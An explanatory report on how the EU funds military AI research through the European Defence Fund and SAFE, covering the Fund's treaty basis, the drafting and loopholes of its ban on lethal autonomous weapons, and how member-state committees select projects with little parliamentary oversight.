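# Democratic oversight of military AI research financed as industrial policy

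## How defence AI research became industrial policy, and what oversight of it consists of

Democratic oversight of military research is the ability of elected parliaments, and of the auditors, courts and ombudsmen who inform them, to influence what a government pays scientists and companies to develop for its armed forces. Parliaments have traditionally exercised it through the defence budget. A minister asks for money, a defence committee questions the minister, and the chamber votes. Governments now fund part of their military artificial intelligence (AI) research through programmes for industry, science and the single market, where different committees and rules apply. The clearest example is the European Defence Fund (EDF), through which the European Union has funded joint defence research and development by companies and institutes since 2021.

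The European Commission, the Union's executive, proposes EU laws and runs the Fund through DG DEFIS, its department for defence industry and space. Most EU laws pass under the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Council, made up of member states' ministers, and the directly elected European Parliament must agree on the text. The Commission then carries out the law through implementing acts, which member states usually check in a committee and on which Parliament does not vote. Inside Parliament, the committee on industry, research and energy (ITRE) led the work on the Fund's law. The security and defence body (SEDE), now a full committee, was then a subcommittee of the foreign affairs committee.

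### What military AI research covers

Target recognition software labels what a camera, radar or other sensor detects, such as a tank, a lorry or a person with a rifle. Autonomous vehicles are drones, ground robots and boats that can find their way, hold formation or avoid obstacles without a remote pilot. Decision support software may merge many sensor feeds into one map, rank possible targets or suggest a course of action to a commander.

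Two projects from the European Defence Fund's first call for proposals, in 2021, were EICACS, which received €74.8 million for collaborative air combat between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and EPIIC, which received €75 million for new pilot interfaces. Brunet (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, a study for the Barcelona peace research centre Centre Delàs, found that a significant number of the 60 projects in that call mention AI explicitly, and judged that most of the others probably use it in some subsystem. Brunet argues that it would be essential to know whether each system can react on its own to an unexpected situation, and how.

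Engineers settle much of this at the research stage. Suppose a recogniser flags 95 percent of tanks and wrongly flags 1 percent of civilian vehicles. On a test range with 100 tanks and 100 lorries, it looks excellent because it flags 95 tanks and only one lorry. In a district with 10 tanks and 10,000 civilian vehicles, the same software flags nine or ten tanks and about a hundred civilian vehicles, so roughly nine flags in ten are wrong. The people who chose the mix of vehicles on the test range therefore also chose which error rate the army would see.

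Another early choice is how to divide work between the software and the operator. A research team can build a drone that proposes a target and waits for a person to confirm it, or one that attacks unless a person objects within a few seconds. Both designs involve a person, but the second can attack without the operator doing anything. Lawyers and ethicists discuss this difference in terms of meaningful human control, the test of whether people really decide which targets to select and attack. Once the radio link, screen and tactics are designed for the faster version, adding a confirmation step may require a better link or make the weapon slower than the customer ordered.

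Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states party to review the legality of every new weapon, and armies can retest a system, retrain the model or restrict its use. But these checks come after much of the money has been spent, and the reviewers depend heavily on the test data that the developers chose to collect.

### From an industry request to an EU fund

The defence industry asked for EU research money years before the Union offered any. In 2010, according to Brunet, the sector's most important lobby group, the AeroSpace and Defence Industries Association of Europe (ASD), called for significant EU funding. The Commission first proposed EU-funded military research in the summer of 2013, according to *European military industry*, an article by the Dutch anti-arms-trade group Stop Wapenhandel. That December, the member states' heads of state and government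 backed a first trial programme.

Parliament initiated a small pilot project on defence research, and Parliament and the Council set aside money for it in the EU budgets for 2015 and 2016, according to the European Defence Agency's *Preparatory Action on Defence Research* (2017). A pilot project funds a trial before any law on the subject exists. A preparatory action, the usual next step, works the same way for up to three years. At this stage, Parliament therefore had a say over the money but no law to amend.

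In March 2015 Elżbieta Bieńkowska, the commissioner for the internal market and industry, convened a "Group of Personalities" to advise on the preparatory action and what should follow it. The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), an EU agency, drafted the Group's report with the members' assistants and Commission officials, and published it as *European Defence Research* (2016). The 16 members included the chief executives of Airbus, BAE Systems, Finmeccanica (now Leonardo), Indra, MBDA and Saab, a manager of the aircraft supplier Liebherr-Aerospace who chaired a group in the industry association ASD, and the heads of the research organisations Fraunhofer and TNO. Nine seats therefore went to likely recipients of the money or their association. The others went to the EU's foreign policy chief, Federica Mogherini, former ministers and policy experts. The European Parliament had one member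 in the Group, Michael Gahler, and the French and Polish parliaments had one each.

The Group based its case on falling spending. Bieńkowska wrote in the preface that member states had cut their spending on defence research and technology, the part of research and development that runs from basic research to technology demonstration, by 27.6 percent between 2006 and 2013. Less than 10 percent of this spending went to joint research, against an agreed target of 20 percent. The members recommended €75 to 100 million for the preparatory action and at least €3.5 billion for a full programme from 2021 to 2027, based on the treaty's research articles. A committee of member state representatives would take the decisions under the Commission's stewardship. The members also proposed a permanent advisory board, modelled on the Group, with direct access to the top of the EU institutions. They gave the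 European Parliament no task in their key recommendations.

The Preparatory Action on Defence Research spent €90 million between 2017 and 2019, and the European Defence Industrial Development Programme added €500 million for developing equipment in 2019 and 2020. Parliament and Council had adopted the second programme as an ordinary law, and in 2021 they replaced it with the EDF Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021). The Fund started with about €8 billion for seven years, and an increase in 2024 raised this to €9.453 billion. Of that, €3.151 billion is for research actions, which seek new knowledge, and €6.302 billion is for development actions, which design, build and test products. The research share is close to what the Group had asked for, and the development share is in addition to it.

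### What each treaty article gives Parliament

The EU can act only where its treaties allow it, and every EU law names the treaty articles it is based on. The choice of article also determines the procedure for adopting the law, and therefore Parliament's role. The relevant articles are in the Treaty on European Union (TEU) and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU).

| Articles | Subject | Who decides | What Parliament can do |
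|---|---|---|---|
| 173 TFEU | Competitiveness of industry | Parliament and Council | Amend or reject the law |
| 182, 183 and 188 TFEU | Research programmes and the rules for taking part | Parliament and Council on the multi-year framework programme and the participation rules; the Council on specific programmes | Amend or reject the framework and the rules; give an opinion on specific programmes |
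| 24, 36 and 42 TEU | Foreign, security and defence policy | The Council, as a rule unanimously | Hear the EU's foreign policy chief, put questions, make recommendations |
| 122 TFEU | Economic emergencies | The Council, on a proposal from the Commission | No vote; talks on the budget effects since 2020 |

The Fund's law rests on the industry and research articles in the first two rows. In *European support to the defence industry*, Brehon (2025), a budget specialist and honorary adviser to the Senate, calls this a procedural loophole. Military matters need a unanimous Council, but arms makers are companies, and the Union has full authority to legislate on industry and the internal market. Brehon notes that the Union adopted all its defence industry funds this way, which made the Commission a key player in defence.

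A measure based on Article 173 must serve industrial competitiveness, so Article 3 of the EDF Regulation sets the Fund's general objective as fostering the competitiveness, efficiency and innovation capacity of Europe's defence industry. The same article ties the projects to defence capability priorities that member states agree under foreign and security policy. Parliament therefore co-legislates on the Fund, but governments set its military priorities in a forum where Parliament is at most consulted.

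Article 41(2) TEU also keeps the costs of operations with military or defence implications out of the EU budget. Member states pay these costs themselves, mostly each for its own troops, and cover common costs through a joint fund. Brehon puts the common costs of the Union's military operations at €628 million over twenty years, about 10 to 15 percent of the operations' total cost. The joint fund is now the European Peace Facility, which has €17 billion for 2021 to 2027. Its most visible use is military aid to Ukraine. The Council decides on it unanimously, and Parliament does not vote on its budget.

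A grant to a consortium that designs a drone is not an operating cost of this kind, so the EU budget can fund it. The EDF Regulation keeps within this limit by excluding the production or use of weapons from its definition of a development action. The Union can therefore finance the design and testing of an uncrewed vehicle from a budget that Parliament helps to adopt, while governments pay to send the vehicle on an operation with money outside that budget. A parliamentary inquiry that followed the vehicle from design to deployment would have to cover both funding systems.

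### SAFE, a defence instrument without a parliamentary vote

The Commission based Security Action for Europe (SAFE) on Article 122 of the EU's Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Council adopt measures without Parliament's approval. It proposed the regulation in March 2025, and the Council adopted it ten weeks later, on 27 May. Under SAFE, the Commission can borrow up to €150 billion on the markets and lend it to member states for joint purchases of defence equipment. The loans run for up to 45 years. They are guaranteed by the EU budget's headroom, the margin between what the Union may collect from its members and what it plans to spend.

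Parliament could discuss the budget effects of the SAFE loans with the Council, but it had no power to block or change the loans. A joint declaration of December 2020, described in the European Parliament's *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU* (2025), provides for such discussions on emergency proposals. The two institutions' delegations met twice on SAFE, on 8 April and 21 May 2025. According to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*, Parliament's delegation concluded that the Union would have to reserve part of the headroom for 35 years from 2036.

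Parliament's legal affairs committee then backed a court case by 20 votes to none, with three abstentions, Eunews reported. On 20 August 2025 Parliament asked the Court of Justice to annul the regulation (Case C-560/25). According to a note by the Council's lawyers, the Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025), Parliament argues that SAFE pursues industrial policy in the field of defence and so belonged under Article 173, and that the Council did not properly explain its choice of article. Gomart, Bellamy and colleagues (2025), mostly centre-right members, objected in a written question to the Commission that the Council's choice deprives Parliament of its scrutiny. They included Gahler, the only member of the European Parliament in the Group of Personalities ten years earlier.

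The Commission answers that Article 122 is the only appropriate basis. Parliament supports the aims of SAFE and asked the Court to keep its effects in place until a new law replaces it, so a victory for Parliament would not stop the loans. Bonini (2026), in *Kubilius*, reported that the defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, told a member of Parliament the same in May 2026. Chieze, in *The European Parliament’s Challenge to SAFE*, expects the Court to uphold the regulation, but accepts that its objectives resemble those of industrial policy and warns that emergency procedures are becoming normal. The case was still open in mid-August 2026. Lending has continued in the meantime. According to Euronews' *Brussels approves Hungary’s €5.4bn defence loan* (2026), Hungary's loan was approved in late October as the first round closed, and governments were already considering a second SAFE by June.

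National parliaments have been harder to avoid. Italy had €14.9 billion in SAFE loans reserved for it, but in late July 2026 its foreign minister announced that the government would use the whole sum, then corrected himself within hours. A senator from the governing coalition pointed out that the decision belonged to the legislature. Arianna Vedaschi and Sergio Sulmicelli, in Verfassungsblog's *SAFE and Italy's Hesitation* (2026), argue from this episode that parliamentary control over money is a condition of a legitimate common defence, not merely an obstacle to it. Their example concerns loans that count as national debt. Grants from the Fund go directly from the EU budget to the consortium, and national parliaments have no comparable chance to object.

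### For and against the industrial label

The case for treating defence research as industrial policy rests partly on scale. By March 2025 the Fund had committed €5.4 billion, and about half of all collaborative defence research at EU level now runs through it, according to Clapp's briefing for Parliament's research service, *The interim evaluation of the European Defence Fund*. In its first year it matched or exceeded national spending on defence research and development in 15 member states. It also makes companies work across borders, which member states had promised one another for years but had not delivered. The rules require at least three organisations from three countries, and the average project has 19 from eight.

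On oversight, the stronger argument is that treating defence research as industrial policy gives Parliament a vote. Because the Fund rests on Article 173 and the research articles, Parliament could negotiate its text, and the resulting law bans funding for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. If governments had set up the same programme under foreign and defence policy, Parliament could only have made recommendations. Campaigners object to the industrial label, but Parliament has gone to court to have it applied to SAFE because that would give Parliament a vote.

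Critics object mainly to industry's influence. Brunet points to the make-up of the Group of Personalities and to phrases that he traces from the arms lobby through the Group's report into the Fund's calls and the winning proposals. The later list of participants fits his account. In Clapp's figures, the six organisations with the most EDF projects are Thales, Leonardo, Indra, Fraunhofer, Saab and TNO, and the heads of all but Thales sat in the Group. This is limited evidence of influence, because these are also among the largest defence research organisations in Europe and would have won many projects under almost any rules, as Thales did without a seat. The membership does show that the Commission heard the views of the other five before it wrote the rules.

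A second objection is that if a law exists to make an industry competitive, its evaluators will look for competitiveness. The Commission's interim evaluation of June 2025 credits the Fund with less duplication, more small firms and more cross-border cooperation. None of these results shows whether a target recogniser has been tested realistically. Applicants do face an ethics review, since Article 7 of the EDF Regulation requires projects to respect international law and obliges the Commission to reject ethically unacceptable proposals. But that review only screens individual proposals and does not change the purpose for which the Commission spends the money. The Commission now wants to move this research into a European Competitiveness Fund after 2027.

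Brehon also raises a concern from the member states' perspective. Under defence policy, each government holds a veto and answers for it at home. In the Fund, the Commission decides after a committee of national representatives has given its opinion. Brehon doubts that such a committee, which tries to include everyone, should be choosing the armies' equipment. He sees the Fund as a substitute for a transfer of powers over armaments that the European Parliament debated and rejected in 2019.

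### Four questions to ask of any oversight arrangement

Parliament voted on the EDF Regulation in 2021, and Parliament and the Council still set the Fund's total every year. A project team may choose its test data or its operator's role years after the 2021 vote, and the annual total does not determine either choice. Asking whether a parliament has a vote is therefore not enough to compare oversight arrangements.

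Refusing here means stopping a law, a topic, a grant or a purchase with legal effect, so advice that the executive may ignore does not count. The European Parliament could refuse the law on the Fund but had no power to refuse anything on SAFE. The programme committee, made up of member state representatives, holds the power to refuse the yearly work programme, which lists the research topics and their budgets.

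To oversee a military AI project, a member of parliament or an auditor needs to know which functions the system automates and how its developers will test it. A project title and a budget figure do not provide that information. The full documents may be secret for good military reasons, so it matters whether anyone outside the executive has the clearance to read them.

Oversight depends partly on who can correct a decision already taken, for instance by attaching conditions to a grant, suspending payments or ordering new tests. Courts can do this too, but they can be slow. In the SAFE case, loans were being paid out more than a year after Parliament filed its action.

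The remaining question, at what stage, applies to each of the others. A project passes from the funding law to the yearly topics, the selection of proposals, the ethics review, the research itself, and finally purchase and use. A power that exists at one stage may be missing at the next. An accountability gap here means a decision that affects what a system does and that nobody outside the executive can inspect, refuse or correct. In the case of the tank recogniser, a parliament might approve the funding law and, ten years later, question a minister about the civilian vehicles the army had hit. If nobody outside the executive could have read the test plan in between, the gap is the engineers' decision to test on a hundred tanks and a hundred lorries.

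## The funding ban on autonomous weapons in the 2021 European Defence Fund law

The European Parliament did settle one question of weapon design in advance, in Article 10(6) of the EU regulation on the Fund, which bars the Fund from supporting certain weapons that select and attack people without human control. The ban covers only EU money, so a member state can still develop such a weapon at its own expense.

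The article excludes two categories from funding. The first is any product or technology whose use, development or production "applicable international law" prohibits, such as biological and chemical weapons, which treaties ban. The second covers weapons that no treaty bans. Projects that develop a lethal autonomous weapon cannot be funded if, in "strikes against humans", the weapon would select and engage targets "without the possibility for meaningful human control". An exception allows the Fund to pay for early warning systems and for countermeasures "for defensive purposes". The regulation defines 24 terms, but not lethal autonomous weapon, meaningful human control or countermeasure.

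### How the ban got into the law

The Commission's proposal of June 2018 mentioned autonomous weapons only in a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede a law's articles and explain them without creating obligations. The recital gave weapons "specifically designed to carry out lethal strikes without any human control" as an example of products whose eligibility should depend on developments in international law. No treaty prohibited such weapons, so the Fund could have paid for them.

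The European Parliament had already taken a position on autonomous weapons in September 2018, when its members adopted a resolution by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions (*Resolution on autonomous weapon systems*, 2018). They called on governments to agree a common position before a UN meeting that November, and defined the weapons as systems without meaningful human control over the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets. Such resolutions do not bind the Council, but the Fund's law gave members a chance to make the definition binding.

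Two days later, according to Parltrack, a website that collects parliamentary documents, an amendment in the foreign affairs committee proposed a recital ruling out Fund money for weapons of this kind. Parltrack's *26 Amendments of Reinhard BÜTIKOFER related to 2018/0254(COD)* shows that Bütikofer, the Greens' defence spokesman, proposed an article that would also exclude work on only a part of such a weapon, including software and AI features. In December the plenary adopted its amendments by 337 votes to 178, with 109 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *European Defence Fund 2021–2027* (2018). Members kept the definition in an article but applied the language on partial contributions only to weapons of mass destruction, so the explicit reference to AI components was gone before Parliament met the governments.

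Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated in closed meetings called trilogues. After the first, on 16 January 2019, Romania, which chaired the Council, proposed a much narrower ban in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency Compromise Proposals in follow-up to the first trilogue* (2019). A week later, the draft negotiating mandate, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), no longer included even this narrower ban.

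| Text | Autonomous weapons that the Fund could not support |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, June 2018 | None, unless international law came to prohibit them |
| Parliament's amendment, December 2018 | Those "without meaningful human control over the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets" |
| Council Presidency draft, 18 January 2019 | Those "specifically designed to prevent human control over the engagement decisions" in lethal strikes |
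| Draft Council mandate, 25 January 2019 | None, unless international law came to prohibit them |
| Law, April 2021 | Those "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over selection and engagement, in strikes against humans |

The negotiators reached a deal at the last trilogue, on 19 February. In an undated press release from the morning after, *Deal on EU fund a worrying gift to defence industry*, the Greens/EFA group takes credit for getting the ban restored overnight. The Council's January drafts support at least the claim that the ban came from Parliament's side. Parliament endorsed the deal in April 2019, and a later Council note on that vote already contains the ban in almost its final wording.

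### What the change of words let in

Parliament's amendment would have made funding depend on whether people control the attack, whereas the law makes it depend on whether they could. For example, a drone might have one mode in which an operator confirms each target and another in which it attacks by itself. The second mode would have been a reason to refuse funding under Parliament's wording, but under the law the first mode is a reason to grant it, because it makes human control possible. The Fund does not consider which mode an army later uses.

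The law is stricter than the Presidency's January draft because the designer's purpose no longer matters. Few engineers set out to prevent human control, but they may leave out a radio link to save weight or to make a drone harder to jam. Under the draft, that motive would have kept the project eligible.

The words "strikes against humans" limit the ban to one class of target, a limit that Parliament's version did not have. Parliament's version also referred to "individual" targets, and the law drops that word. An officer who sends drones to attack whatever vehicles they find in a valley controls the area but not the individual targets, which would have counted against funding such a system under Parliament's text. The law mentions selection decisions without saying how specific they must be, so an applicant could argue that choosing the valley is a selection decision.

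The exception for defensive systems also came from the European Parliament. Federico Santopinto, of the French institute IRIS, notes in *The EU, Artificial Military Intelligence and Autonomous Lethal Weapons* (2024) that members had already left autonomous air defence out of their 2018 definition of autonomous weapons. Early warning systems are sensors and don't attack anything, so the exception matters mainly for countermeasures.

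The ban is also limited by its wording, which covers "actions for the development of" such weapons. It applies to both research and development actions, so a consortium cannot avoid it by calling its project research. But a research project on recognising people in drone video is not clearly the development of a weapon. Bütikofer's wording on software and AI features would have covered such a project if its results were meant for a banned weapon.

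### Four systems under the clause

Anna Turek, a lawyer at the European Parliament writing in a personal capacity, analysed the clause for the disarmament group Article 36 in *The European Defence Fund: autonomous weapons and the EU budget* (2024). Neither Turek nor Santopinto applies it to a list of particular weapons, so the answers below are inferences from its wording, except where Turek or Santopinto is named.

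A drone that searches an area, recognises a tank and dives at it without human approval is eligible for funding if "against humans" in the ban refers to the intended target. "Lethal" already covers weapons that kill, so "against humans" would add almost nothing if killing the tank's crew were enough. Turek discusses the phrase alongside the campaign against anti-personnel autonomous weapons, whose sensors detect people, which also supports this reading. The drone would stay eligible even if it mistook one civilian lorry in a hundred for a tank, because the ban does not depend on error rates.

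Twenty drones could fly towards an air defence network as a swarm, detect its radar emissions and divide the targets among themselves. Parliament's 2018 amendment would probably have excluded this swarm from funding, since no person controls the attack on each radar. The 2021 law allows it because the ban covers only strikes against people, and radars are objects. If the operator can call the drones back, the consortium could also argue that the swarm is under meaningful human control.

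A project to develop software that ranks people as possible targets looks eligible if the software fires nothing and an officer approves or rejects each target. Santopinto warns, however, that the line between supporting a decision and making it can be very thin when a system presses detailed options on its user. An officer who receives 300 proposals in two hours has an average of 24 seconds for each, including the time to look at the evidence. The clause doesn't settle whether control is still meaningful at that speed. It sets no minimum time, and because it requires only the "possibility" of meaningful control, the consortium can answer that the officer could always take longer. Applicants do have to explain in the ethics review how people stay in control.

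A gun that shoots down uncrewed drones without waiting for an operator is eligible for funding on two grounds, because it does not strike humans and it is a defensive countermeasure. The countermeasure exception becomes important when a defensive system can kill people. Santopinto points out that autonomous air defence can shoot down crewed aircraft as well as missiles, and that armies can use some systems against ground targets, as Russia is said to do with its S-300 missiles. A sentry gun that fires at people approaching a base is even harder to classify. "Countermeasure" normally suggests a response to an incoming weapon, which would exclude the sentry gun, but its maker could fairly call its purpose defensive.

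The clearest case for refusing funding is a drone that hunts people and has no link through which anyone could approve or stop an attack. The ban matters in practice because jamming cuts radio links, which gives armies a reason to want such drones. The maker could still argue that the operator exercised control at launch by choosing the place and time. To reject that argument, the Commission would have to find that such control is not "meaningful".

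### A legal precedent or a loose test

Turek sees the clause as a step forward. By her account, it is the first binding international act to address autonomy in weapons explicitly, and all 27 governments voted for it. Some of them had opposed the term "meaningful human control" in international debates but accepted it in Brussels as a test that officials can apply. Projects that pass the test must still comply with international law and ethical principles. This mix of a ban and positive duties resembles the two-tier treaty that many states and campaigners want.

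Turek also infers from the second layer that EU lawmakers thought existing international law insufficient. That is true of Parliament, but the governments were ready in January 2019 to do without the second layer, so their later vote shows little more than that they found it acceptable. Turek's main recommendation is that the Fund's officials explain in international talks how they apply the test to real proposals.

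Santopinto reads the same words as permissive because they require human control but not a human decision before each attack. On his reading, a company could build a weapon that fires at people by itself, provided it adds a supervisor who watches and need not act. A drone that waits for confirmation and a drone that attacks unless somebody objects would both pass. He adds that the exception for countermeasures has no clear limits, and concludes that the Fund could legally pay for autonomous lethal technology if the Commission wanted it to.

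Turek traces the ban's looseness to Parliament. In a resolution of January 2021, three months before the Fund became law, members insisted that human operators must always take the decision to select a target and use lethal force. The same resolution called autonomous weapons lawful as a last resort under strict human control, and demanded a ban on "killer robots" without explaining how these differ. Turek also cites a clearer resolution of February 2022, in which members called for negotiations on a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. None of these texts specifies how much human control is enough.

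Santopinto's argument about the passive supervisor is open to one objection. A person who cannot understand an attack or stop it in time does not have meaningful control in any ordinary sense, so the word "meaningful" should exclude the worst arrangements. But the clause also contains the words "the possibility for", which weaken this objection because a consortium could point to what a more attentive operator could have done. Santopinto does not rely on those words. His critique is therefore strong for weapons with a supervisor and weaker for weapons with none. He also found no information, as of April 2024, that the EU budget had paid for autonomous lethal technology. That could be because the clause deters applicants, because the Commission is cautious or because outsiders see few details of the projects.

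EU lawmakers have not settled on the wording either. The Council would exclude lethal autonomous systems outside "a responsible human command-and-control chain" from AGILE, a proposed fast-track programme for defence technology, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States adopt EU Council mandate to negotiate with European Parliament*.

In practice, the Commission interprets Article 10(6) when it selects proposals. A refused applicant can challenge that interpretation before the EU courts, but an applicant that wins a grant has no reason to. Parliament could bring the challenge instead. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which Parliament also used against SAFE, lets it contest a Commission decision without showing that the decision affects it. Parliament would have to act within about two months and would need to know how the weapon selects its targets.

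### What a UN treaty would change

The first layer of the article changes with international law. Recital 10 of the law, in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*, makes the eligibility of new defence products "subject to developments in international law". A treaty banning some autonomous weapons would make them ineligible without a new vote in Brussels, and it could go beyond the second layer, for instance by covering weapons that attack vehicles. The word "applicable" in the article leaves it unclear whether treaties that only some member states have joined would count. Poland and Finland, for example, have never joined the convention that bans cluster munitions.

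States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where they decide by consensus. They have agreed on eleven non-binding principles. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a treaty by 2026, and in 2023, according to the organisation Article 36, 164 states voted for a General Assembly resolution that stressed the urgency of the matter. In April 2024, however, Santopinto described the talks as stalling. France, Germany and the EU delegation had not persuaded other states to adopt a common interpretation of human control. The convention's members had asked the Geneva group to report to a review conference in 2026. Without a treaty, the first layer does not cover autonomous weapons as a class, and the Commission has no agreed international definition to help it apply the second.

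### What Parliament gave up elsewhere in the law

Parliament sought several things in the negotiations besides the ban, and it did not get most of the powers it had asked for over later decisions. The most important of these concerned the yearly work programmes, which the Commission had proposed to adopt by implementing act. Parliament's amendments replaced implementing acts with delegated acts, under which Parliament and the Council give the Commission a power they can revoke. Parliament also wanted delegated acts for grants to development projects. In the Council's January table, the space for a compromise on these new rules is blank, which means, according to the explanatory note, that the amendment was not accepted. The final law requires implementing acts for both the work programmes and the grants.

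Under Parliament's proposal, as reproduced in the table, either institution could have revoked the Commission's power at any time, but existing programmes would have stayed in force. The amendment contains no express right to object to a single programme, so it would not have given Parliament a vote on each topic. Its main effect would have been to let members who disliked a topic on autonomous targeting threaten to end the whole arrangement, which would have given the Commission a reason to consult them first.

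In the same negotiation, member states gained more control over grants than the Commission had proposed. Its proposal required implementing acts, and therefore a vote by the member states' committee, only for grants to development actions. The law also requires them for research grants.

Parliament also lost a say over how the money is split between research and development. It had wanted the Commission to move no more than 10 percent of the money between the two, and only within the annual budget procedure, in which Parliament votes. The law allows 20 percent and does not mention that procedure. With the current research budget, the Commission could shift about €630 million.

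Several proposed exclusions also disappeared, including those for white phosphorus, depleted uranium ammunition and weapons of mass destruction. Greens/EFA concluded that the Fund could now pay for new nuclear weapons. That claim rests on the lack of an explicit exclusion in the law, not on a plan to fund such weapons. The same claim would be false for chemical and biological weapons, which the first layer of exclusions covers.

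The result on ethics was mixed. Parliament secured a reference to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a duty to report on the ethics procedures and a rule that the Commission must reject unacceptable proposals, where the first draft had said "may". The Commission's draft had also provided for ethics checks during a project and for ending an unacceptable project at any time. Parliament and the Council both kept the checks in their own versions, but the Presidency's compromise deleted them. If a consortium won a grant for a drone that waits for confirmation before attacking, then redesigned it in the second year to attack unless someone objects, it might not have to report the change. Participants must report changes that affect their eligibility, but this duty is in the article on who may take part and does not clearly extend to what they are building.

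When Parliament voted on the deal in April 2019, the Greens tabled sixteen amendments and the Left group tabled one. Parliament adopted only the industry committee's text, which contained the ban on autonomous weapons and left the choice of yearly topics to the Commission and the member states.

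## Choosing the projects: annual work programmes and the committee of member states

The 2021 law leaves the yearly topics to the Commission and the member states, so the choices that shape a particular AI project follow an annual cycle. The 2025 cycle opened with a list of topics in January 2025, and the Commission aimed to sign the grants by the end of 2026. Representatives of the 27 governments vote first on the topics and then on the winners, but members of the European Parliament vote on neither.

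### From military priorities to research topics

Defence ministries first agree on what Europe's armed forces lack, mainly in a shared list called the Capability Development Plan. DG DEFIS turns these priorities into a draft work programme. According to the European Commission's *The European Defence Fund in detail*, it works closely with the programme committee and involves the European Defence Agency and the EU's diplomatic service.

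Article 24 of the EDF Regulation requires the programme to set out the research topics in detail. Most topics must fall into one of three fields: keeping forces supplied and protected, information and command systems, and "engagement and effectors" (weapons and the means of using them). AI can appear in all three. Topics in the part of the programme for disruptive technologies do not have to fit these fields.

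"Where appropriate", the programme also contains functional requirements, which state what the finished product has to do. This is the earliest point at which anyone could write a safety condition into a particular project. A topic on target recognition could, for instance, require applicants to test their software on a realistic mix of tanks and civilian lorries. The law lets the Commission and the committee decide whether a topic needs such a requirement.

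Outsiders normally see the topics only when they are final. A copy of the European Commission's *2026 call topic descriptions* (2025) on a Slovenian government website still carries the label "SENSITIVE UNTIL ADOPTION". Later changes make the programme harder to follow. The decision behind the European Commission's *2025 call topics description* (2025) covered only "Part 2" of that year's programme. It also amended two earlier decisions, from 2023 and 2024, on passing grant money to third parties. The decision on the 2026 programme amended the 2025 one, and the Commission amended the 2026 topics in February 2026.

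### The vote on the programme

The Commission adopts the work programme as an implementing act under the examination procedure, which Regulation (EU) No 182/2011 lays down for many kinds of Commission decision. A committee of national officials votes on the draft by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The Commission must adopt the draft if such a majority supports it and may not adopt it if such a majority opposes it.

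Often neither side reaches a qualified majority, and the committee then gives "no opinion". In most policy fields the Commission may still adopt the draft, unless a simple majority of countries opposes it. Under Article 34 of the EDF Regulation, it may not. If 14 countries with 70 percent of the population voted for a programme and the other 13 abstained, the Commission could usually adopt it in most other fields, but not in the Fund, because the draft would be one country short of a qualified majority. Four countries with more than 35 percent of the population can also block a draft by abstaining. Germany, France, Italy and any fourth country would be enough.

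Other articles suggest why governments wanted this rule. They are the future customers and often pay part of the cost. The Fund's basic rate for building a prototype is 20 percent of the eligible costs, and Article 21 requires at least two countries to declare that they intend to buy the product or use the technology. Without broad support among governments, a topic could lead to a prototype that nobody buys. This reasoning is weaker for research actions, which the Fund can pay for in full.

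If the committee gives no opinion on a draft, the Commission can submit an amended version within two months or, within one month, take the original to an appeal committee, where countries usually send more senior representatives. Under the 2011 regulation, if the appeal committee also gives no opinion, the Commission may adopt the draft. Governments can therefore be sure of stopping a topic only if a qualified majority votes against it on appeal.

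### Calls, scores and the second vote

In 2025 the Commission published the programme on 30 January and opened the calls for proposals on 19 February, according to slides by DG DEFIS in SBRA's *European Defence Fund 2025*. The European Commission's *Record response to European Defence Fund 2025 call* (2025) reports that companies and institutes submitted 410 proposals, 38 percent more than the year before, for €1.065 billion.

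Independent experts help the Commission score the proposals. Under Article 26, it recruits them through calls addressed to defence ministries, other public bodies, universities, research institutes, business associations and defence companies. Their home countries check their security credentials. The Commission must keep experts away from matters in which they have a conflict of interest, but it does not publish their names. It informs the programme committee of the list once a year, and the article does not mention a similar duty towards Parliament. Secrecy may protect the experts from lobbying and espionage, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether anyone who scored an AI proposal had experience testing machine learning systems.

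The experts scored the 2025 proposals on the six criteria in Article 12:

- excellence or potential for disruption in defence
- innovation in the European defence industry
- the industry's competitiveness
- independence from suppliers outside the EU
- new cross-border cooperation
- the quality and efficiency of the work

None of the award criteria mentions safety, reliability or human control. A careful test plan could still earn marks for quality, but the law does not require the experts to reward it. A separate ethics screening takes place before the Commission signs a grant.

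Once the Commission has chosen the winners, its award decision goes through the same examination procedure under Article 11, so the committee votes again and a failure to reach an opinion again blocks the decision. By then, a government that rejects the list would usually be blocking awards to its own companies. Projects in the 2025 round have an average of 18 participants from nine countries, and the winners come from 26 of the 27 member states. Clapp cites an expert's suggestion that the EU's habit of balancing effectiveness with broad participation helps to explain who coordinates projects. Clapp thinks the committee probably plays a significant part in this balancing.

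Some money then goes through a further selection on which the committee does not vote. Several of the 2025 projects, which aim to mass-produce cheap drone munitions, will run "sub-calls" that give start-ups and smaller firms up to €60,000 each to add new ideas. Article 11 covers awards by the Commission, so it does not appear to apply when a consortium picks a company to improve a munition's guidance software.

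### What changed in late 2026

In 2026 Parliament and the Council loosened several of these rules through Regulation (EU) 2026/2382. Parliament approved the changes in September, the Council adopted them on 9 October, and they took effect in late November. The Council of the EU's *Simplification* (2026) presents the package containing them as strengthening defence readiness. *Forsvarsberedskap og tilrettelegging av forsvarsinvesteringer knyttet til farlige stoffer (Omnibus V)* (2026), from the Norwegian legal database Europalov, describes the regulation's passage and the reasons for it.

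The compromise text published by the Council of the European Union in June keeps only two criteria for every call, excellence in defence and the quality and efficiency of the work. For each call, the work programme adds one or more criteria from a list of seven, such as competitiveness or the needs of countries most exposed to a conventional attack, and sets the weights and pass marks. Safety is not on the list, so the Commission and the committee cannot add it as a separate criterion, but they can still write it into the functional requirements.

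The new law also allows work programmes to cover several years. According to the recitals, the annual programme made procedures complex and left companies with little predictability. Multi-year programmes weaken oversight because the committee votes less often. If the Commission chose a three-year programme, the committee might vote once on a language model topic and not return to it while the technology changed.

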